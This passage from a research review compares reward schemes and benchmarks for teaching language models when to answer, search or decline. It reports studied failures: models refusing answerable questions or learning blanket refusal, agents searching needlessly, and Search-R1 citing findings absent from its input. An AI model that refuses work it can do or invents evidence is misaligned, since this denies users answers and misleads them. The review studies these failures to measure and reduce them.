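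In one version, each extra search halves the reward. If one search would lead to a correct answer 80% of the time and another response succeeded without searching, a search earns 0.4 points on average, so the model should answer from memory when q, its chance of being right without searching, is above 40%. If a search led to a correct answer only 20% of the time, the threshold would drop to 10%. The model therefore learns when searching is better than relying on memory, which is different from learning when an answer is too risky to give. If neither memory nor the search engine can supply the answer, every choice earns 0 and the reward doesn't teach the model anything.

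The training reduced searching. On NaturalQuestions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 0.64 searches per question and got 56.4% right, while a model trained with an earlier penalty searched once for every question and got 58.9% right. Gul and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on examples with a randomly chosen number of searches, so that it would not settle into always or never searching. They report that its abstentions were competitive with those of a DPO-trained model, whose training required labels for what the model knew.

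Yang and colleagues' method, EchoSpec, uses an error penalty of 0.1, so once the agent has found the original evidence, it should answer if its confidence is above about 9%. A correct answer earns 1 point with that evidence and only 0.25 without it. The agent also earns up to 0.45 points for retrieving the evidence and the articles that lead to it. Because it keeps this bonus whether it answers or declines, the bonus encourages searching without changing the threshold for answering.

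EchoSpec subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When Yang and colleagues added the division back, the agent declined 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps, far too many for a 9% threshold. This is further evidence from full language models that normalization distorts small penalties as well as large ones.

| Method | Reward for declining | Wrong answer | Treatment of searches |
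|---|---|---|---|
| AWA-RL | Varies by question and batch | 0 | No charge |
| BAPO | 0.5 if no response is correct, otherwise 0 | 0 | No charge |
| MASH | Not available in training | 0 | Excess searches reduce the reward for a correct answer |
| EchoSpec | 1 if the evidence is missing, otherwise 0 | −0.1 | Bonus for finding the evidence |

None of the four trains an agent to choose among answering, searching and declining with a penalty for each search. If each search subtracted c from the score, an unskilled agent that searched and then declined would score −c, while one that declined immediately would score 0. The agent could therefore learn to decline before it learned to use search results. MASH avoids this by reducing the reward only for correct answers, so a failed search does not lower the score.

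### Needless searches and early refusals

Existing models often don't weigh penalties sensibly. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that could either answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, with points deducted for consulting. At the largest deduction, even a correct answer from the expert scored −0.5 or less, so consulting was always worse than guessing. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions. Raising the deduction for waiting from 0 to 0.1 points made four of the models consult more often.

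In a related test on TriviaQA, a separate program applied the expected-score rule to choose between the model's answer and the expert's. This raised scores by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. The program did just as well when it used the model's average accuracy in place of its confidence in each answer, so the improvement came from comparing expected scores correctly, not from knowing which questions the model could answer. A search agent has to make the same comparison, although searching the web differs from consulting an expert and the models in this test couldn't decline.

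Access to search can also make a model less willing to decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% and lowered abstention accuracy on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Most models used more computation on unanswerable questions that they answered anyway than on any others, because they kept searching for something that didn't exist. Irrelevant results led to even more searches.

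The opposite failure is to decline when a search would have found the answer. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) describes models, such as Mistral, that detected a gap in their knowledge but declined without searching. This may be partly because the prompt discouraged searching except for current or obscure information. A scoring scheme that records only the final "I don't know" treats such a response as appropriately cautious, even if one quick query would have answered the question.

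### Answering from poor documents

The value-of-search rule assumes that the agent can tell how a document changes q. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this assumption with a search tool that could refuse a request. Search-R1, an open agent trained with a reward for correct answers, abstained less than 1% of the time on unanswerable questions, even when the tool refused. Instead, it searched more and then answered. In 72% of the episodes where it answered wrongly, its reasoning included a supposed finding that appeared nowhere in its input.

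Misleading documents are harder to handle because they can make a wrong answer look well supported. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia collection, leaving the original evidence in place. The models and trained agents they tested changed 58–73% of their previously correct answers to the false claim. The copies crowded out the evidence in the search results, and the agents stopped searching early. Three agents studied more closely adopted the false claim 25–34% of the time when they still found the evidence, and 70–85% of the time when they didn't.

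An error penalty alone didn't protect against repeated false claims. Training with the penalty raised abstention on questions with missing evidence to 32.5%, compared with 1.4% after training on correctness alone. But with eight copies of the false claim, 69% of previously correct answers still changed, about the same as without the penalty. An agent that treats eight copies as eight independent sources will estimate a high q, so the penalty gives it no reason to search again or decline.

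EchoSpec reduced the share of changed answers to 29%, mainly by first fine-tuning the agent on examples of continuing to search past the repeated claim. The agent's abstentions remained much less selective. It declined 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was available.

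## Whether trained refusals follow what the model knows

EchoSpec's agent had learned to decline more often, but it had only partly learned when to decline. The same could be true of any model trained to abstain. A model's knowledge boundary is the division between questions it can answer reliably and those it can't. More refusals and fewer errors aren't enough to show that a model recognizes this boundary, though researchers often say that models trained to abstain do. The model may have become more likely to refuse any question, or it may react to a surface feature, such as a rare name or a medical term, that happened to accompany difficult questions in training.

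### Telling a boundary from a habit

Suppose models E and F take the same 100-question test. Each would get 60 right if it had to answer everything, and each refuses 30 when allowed to abstain. In the table, precision is the share of a model's refusals that fall on questions it would have got wrong. Recall is the share of all the questions it would have got wrong that it refuses.

| | Model E | Model F |
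|---|---|---|
| Declined | 30 | 30 |
| Declined questions it gets right if it has to answer | 18 | 3 |
| Answered correctly | 42 | 57 |
| Answered wrongly | 28 | 13 |
| Precision of refusals | 40% | 90% |
| Recall of refusals | 30% | 68% |
| Net score (λ = 1) | 14 | 44 |

Model E's refusals are no better than random, because it would correctly answer 60% of the questions it declines, the same share as for those it answers. Model F mostly declines questions that it would get wrong. Recall alone isn't enough to distinguish a good model from one that refuses everything, since refusing everything includes every question the model would get wrong and so gives a recall of 100%. On this test, that model's precision would be only 40%, because it would get only 40% of the declined questions wrong.

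To fill in the second row, an examiner has to make the model answer the questions it declined. Che and colleagues did this with their collapsed models, which answered at least 94% of them correctly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain those refusals.

Model F could still be relying on a surface feature. If the 27 questions it was right to decline were all about medieval history, it may have learned to refuse any question about medieval history. An examiner can check by comparing questions of equal difficulty. Among questions the model gets right 80% of the time when it has to answer, it should refuse about the same share in history as in chemistry. Testing the model on new subjects or formats also helps, because the surface feature may not be correlated with difficulty there. Refusals of translated questions are harder to interpret, because a model may be unable to recall in Finnish a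 fact it can recall in English. The examiner therefore has to make the model answer in Finnish before calling the refusal a mistake.

### Questions with no answer

Many tests of abstention use questions that nobody could answer. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She had divorced in 1965, so the question has no answer, but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre.

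Spotting a question with a false premise takes careful reading, while deciding when to decline to give a stranger's birthday takes some sense of how reliable the model's memory is. TruthRL's prompt specifies separate replies for the two cases: "invalid question" for a false premise and "I don't know" when the model is unsure.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) measures refusals with *UnknownBench*, which has three parts that each pair answerable questions with unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions rest on false premises, contain invented words, or have nouns replaced with things that don't exist. The study samples equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so blanket refusal would show up as a precision of 50%. But an invented word is a surface feature, and a model that refuses whenever it sees one may still make up birthdays for real people.

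### TruthRL on difficult and misleading questions

Wei and colleagues argue that TruthRL makes a model better at recognizing its knowledge boundary. Their main evidence comes from difficult CRAG questions, which they describe as those that almost no method answered correctly. With retrieved documents, Llama trained with TruthRL declined 84.5% of these questions and got the other 15.5% wrong. The versions trained on reference answers or with a binary reward got nearly all the questions wrong.

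A model that refused every question would do even better on this set, so the result is more informative when compared with the whole test, where the TruthRL model declined only 24% of the questions. If it had refused at random, it would have declined about 24% of the difficult questions too. Its refusals therefore follow difficulty, at least the kind that also makes other methods fail. The comparison can't rule out that they follow a surface feature the difficult questions share, such as asking about very recent events.

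The second piece of evidence is weaker. Wei and colleagues also tested CRAG's comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, because questions that name the candidate answers tend to provoke hallucinations. TruthRL cut the error rate from 39.8% to 16.5%, mostly by raising accuracy from 49.5% to 68.9%. Abstention rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so the result is little help in judging whether the model knows when to abstain. The percentages are also consistent with a set of just 103 questions, in which case the trained model abstained on four more than the untrained one.

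Llama had some useful information about its reliability before any further training. When Wei and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and took the most common one, larger samples gave fewer errors, more correct answers and more abstentions. Training on accuracy alone almost eliminated the abstentions. TruthRL may therefore have trained the model to use information it already had.

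### Signals inside the model

Other research suggests that models carry such signals. According to *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the early paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed that the right prompt can elicit a model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, and that these estimates become better calibrated as models get larger.

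Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a possible mechanism for refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but internal features that respond to familiar names suppress the refusal. This would work well when a user asks for the birthday of someone the model has never heard of. But a model can recognize a scientist's name without remembering any of her papers, and that familiarity could then suppress a justified refusal.

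Reasoning models seem to have a similar signal for problems that have no solution. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that they internally register whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

*You Only Pass Once* (2026) helps explain why a useful signal may not produce good refusals on new questions. Its main method doesn't train abstention, but an appendix tests probes on a frozen model, with "cannot answer" as a third output. A probe tested on HellaSwag after training on a different dataset still ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93. Its decisions got worse, though, partly because the cutoff for abstaining came from the training dataset. A probe trained on MuSiQue scored 0.682 on HellaSwag, slightly below the 0.702 the model scored when a prompt simply offered it the third option.

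A developer could adjust a probe's cutoff for each new subject. This is harder after abstention training, because the training builds the cutoff into the model's behaviour.

### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, the model must work out how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, they copied ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question in the copies, so each unanswerable problem has an answerable counterpart.

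Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Precision was generally high, so these models refused too little rather than too much. Size made almost no difference on average among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that training for reasoning made abstention worse. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, where accuracy had improved. Letting one of the reasoning models, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its recall stayed the same or fell. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

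The benchmark also tested Tülu 3 models released at successive stages of post-training. Fine-tuning on examples and then DPO improved abstention on most kinds of question. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced it, which fits the earlier evidence about binary rewards.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem but still gave a definite answer. This resembles the failure in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, though doubt in the written reasoning isn't a reliable signal. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted it as abstention, precision fell, especially for models such as s1.1 that learn to write "Wait" and criticize their own work. A prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision, so some of these failures come from the models' default tendency to answer.

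These results mainly cover questions with no definite answer, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The results don't test what a three-way reward teaches. Pan and colleagues come closer to testing this, because their training questions all had answers, although many were beyond the model's knowledge. They report that on AbstentionBench's questions with no known answer, their 8-billion-parameter model had higher precision and F1 than three newer proprietary models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

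### Moving to new subjects and formats

Gao and colleagues trained Llama on NaturalQuestions and tested it on that dataset and three others. The table shows how many questions it declined to answer after each kind of training, starting with the dataset that was originally easiest for it.

| Test | Right before training | Declined after R-Tuning | Declined after fixed three-way reward | Declined after KARL |
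|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 81.7% | 87.8% | 18.1% | 9.1% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.6% | 35.9% | 32.3% | 23.5% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 55.8% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 32.8% |
| NaturalQuestions | 38.7% | 56.8% | 53.6% | 40.6% |

After training with KARL, the model declined more questions the harder the test was, as it should. Training with the fixed three-way reward had nearly the same effect, except that the model declined slightly more biomedical questions than NaturalQuestions ones, even though it had originally been much better at the biomedical ones. It may have learned to decline based on a question's subject or vocabulary.

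After R-Tuning, the model's refusals clearly did not follow what it knew. It refused most often on ARC-Challenge, the dataset on which it had been most accurate before training, perhaps because the multiple-choice format was new. It had answered at least 69.5% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly before training but refused them afterward. On the few it still answered, it was right 84% of the time, hardly better than its original 81.7%, so its refusals were about as uninformative as model E's.

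The base model matters too. After R-Tuning, Qwen declined 45% of ARC-Challenge questions and 87% of NaturalQuestions, so it at least declined more often on the dataset where it knew less. Pan and colleagues also found that R-Tuning was strong on some datasets with a Qwen model, but with Llama it was the weakest of the methods they tried.

Zhou and colleagues studied transfer between two datasets of questions that may have no answer. They trained Qwen models on TimeQA, which pairs passages of text with questions about facts that change over time. In reinforcement learning, a correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, a right answer earned up to 2, and a wrong answer or an incorrect "No Answer" earned 0. They then tested the models on SQuAD, where the passage may not contain the answer. The precision and recall figures below are calculated from their counts.

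| Model and training | Correct refusals (of 1,531) | Mistaken refusals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 1,266 | 1,047 | 55% | 83% |
| 1.5B, fine-tuned on examples | 1,052 | 665 | 61% | 69% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 | 73% | 1% |
| 7B, none | 193 | 19 | 91% | 13% |
| 7B, fine-tuned on examples | 1,062 | 330 | 76% | 69% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated both correct and mistaken refusals on SQuAD. The model carried over a habit of answering from its training questions. Only 12.4% of those had no answer, so it could earn most of the available reward without ever abstaining. When Zhou and colleagues raised that share to half, the model learned to abstain on everything, and neither habit involves recognizing which questions have answers.

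Fine-tuning the larger model worked better, greatly increasing recall with a moderate loss of precision. But SQuAD is quite similar to TimeQA, since both supply a passage to search. On HellaSwag, 134 of the same model's 167 refusals were on answerable questions.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved a small model's refusals on most of the subjects tested. It interprets the results on little-known facts, including details of Carnatic music, as a sign that abstention transfers beyond the training subjects. However, the largest gains were in mathematics, which was closest to the training data. Success on an obscure subject is also hard to interpret, because a model could do well by refusing anything obscure without judging individual questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned by fine-tuning on examples transfers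 poorly across subjects and models.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on its instructions. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left out that instruction, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model may still have been able to recognize these questions, but it had learned to refuse only when instructed to. Its developers recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, which would work for a company that controls the prompt.

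### What counts as knowing

Wei and colleagues' label for R-Tuning defines ignorance very strictly, counting a question as unknown only if none of 256 samples is right. A question that the model answers correctly only 1% of the time still has about a 92% chance of being labeled known. But with an error penalty of 1, the model should decline even when it has a 49% chance of being right.

The label also depends on how the researchers sample. Wei and colleagues used settings that favour likely words and exclude the least likely ones. If the correct name is excluded, it won't appear no matter how many responses they collect. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses make the model seem to know answers it doesn't, as they do for KARL.

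Retrieved documents can also change the label, by supplying the answer or obscuring it. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore takes retrieval into account when setting training targets, and assigns a refusal only if the model and the documents together don't provide the answer.

Training changes what a model can answer, which complicates any comparison with an earlier version. After training with the fixed three-way reward, Gao and colleagues' Llama declined to answer 53.6% of NaturalQuestions. If the models all gave the same answers to the remaining questions, the untrained model would get about 7% of the declined questions right, and the model trained with a binary reward about 40%. The refusals therefore look very well chosen compared with the untrained model's answers, but often premature compared with the binary-reward model's. A fairer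 test would be to make the abstaining model itself answer the questions it declined.

### What counts as abstaining

Kirichenko and colleagues use a broad definition of abstention, which includes caveats and partial answers. If a model adds that the right dose depends on the dog's weight, their grader could count the response as an abstention even though it names a dose. TruthRL's grader gives no credit to a prediction that contradicts itself, so it can count the same kind of hedging as an error. A model trained under one definition may therefore look worse under the other without any change in what it recognizes.

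Hedged reasoning can also lead to a correct answer. One of TruthRL's sample questions is how many times Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The model found no document saying that she had won it and concluded that the answer was 0. The grader marked this correct because she has never won it. But inferring zero wins from a lack of evidence would produce a false answer whenever the search missed a real award.

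Kirichenko and colleagues' grader agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses, though Pan and colleagues report 82.3% for the same benchmark's grader. If the grader misjudged 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, a model that never abstained would appear to have a recall of 12%, and a true difference of 10 points between two models would shrink to about 7.6. Gains of a point or two on this benchmark are therefore hard to trust. TruthRL's gains were much larger and persisted across three different grader models, with net scores on CRAG between 35.6 and 39.7, compared with 1.9 to 6.5 for the untrained model.

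### Which claims hold up

The best-supported claim is that giving abstentions and errors different rewards can make a model decline mostly harder questions when the test resembles the training data. TruthRL's results on difficult questions suggest this, as do the checks that Mohamadi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues made on declined questions. In both sets of checks, the answers came from a different model than the one that declined, so they show only roughly how hard the questions were for the model that declined them.

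Some evidence suggests that trained refusals still follow what the model knows on new subjects and formats. KARL's refusals rose with difficulty across four datasets, and unlike R-Tuning's, TruthRL's refusals didn't spread to grade-school math. But all of these tests were in English, and average refusal rates can hide many bad decisions about individual questions.

The evidence doesn't support the idea that these models have a general awareness of what they know. A model with that awareness would refuse equally difficult questions at similar rates whatever their subject, and would keep doing so when the prompt no longer mentioned refusing. R-Tuning led to very different refusal rates across subjects for equally difficult questions, and even the fixed three-way reward made Llama too cautious about biomedicine. One model stopped refusing when its prompt no longer included the refusal instruction.
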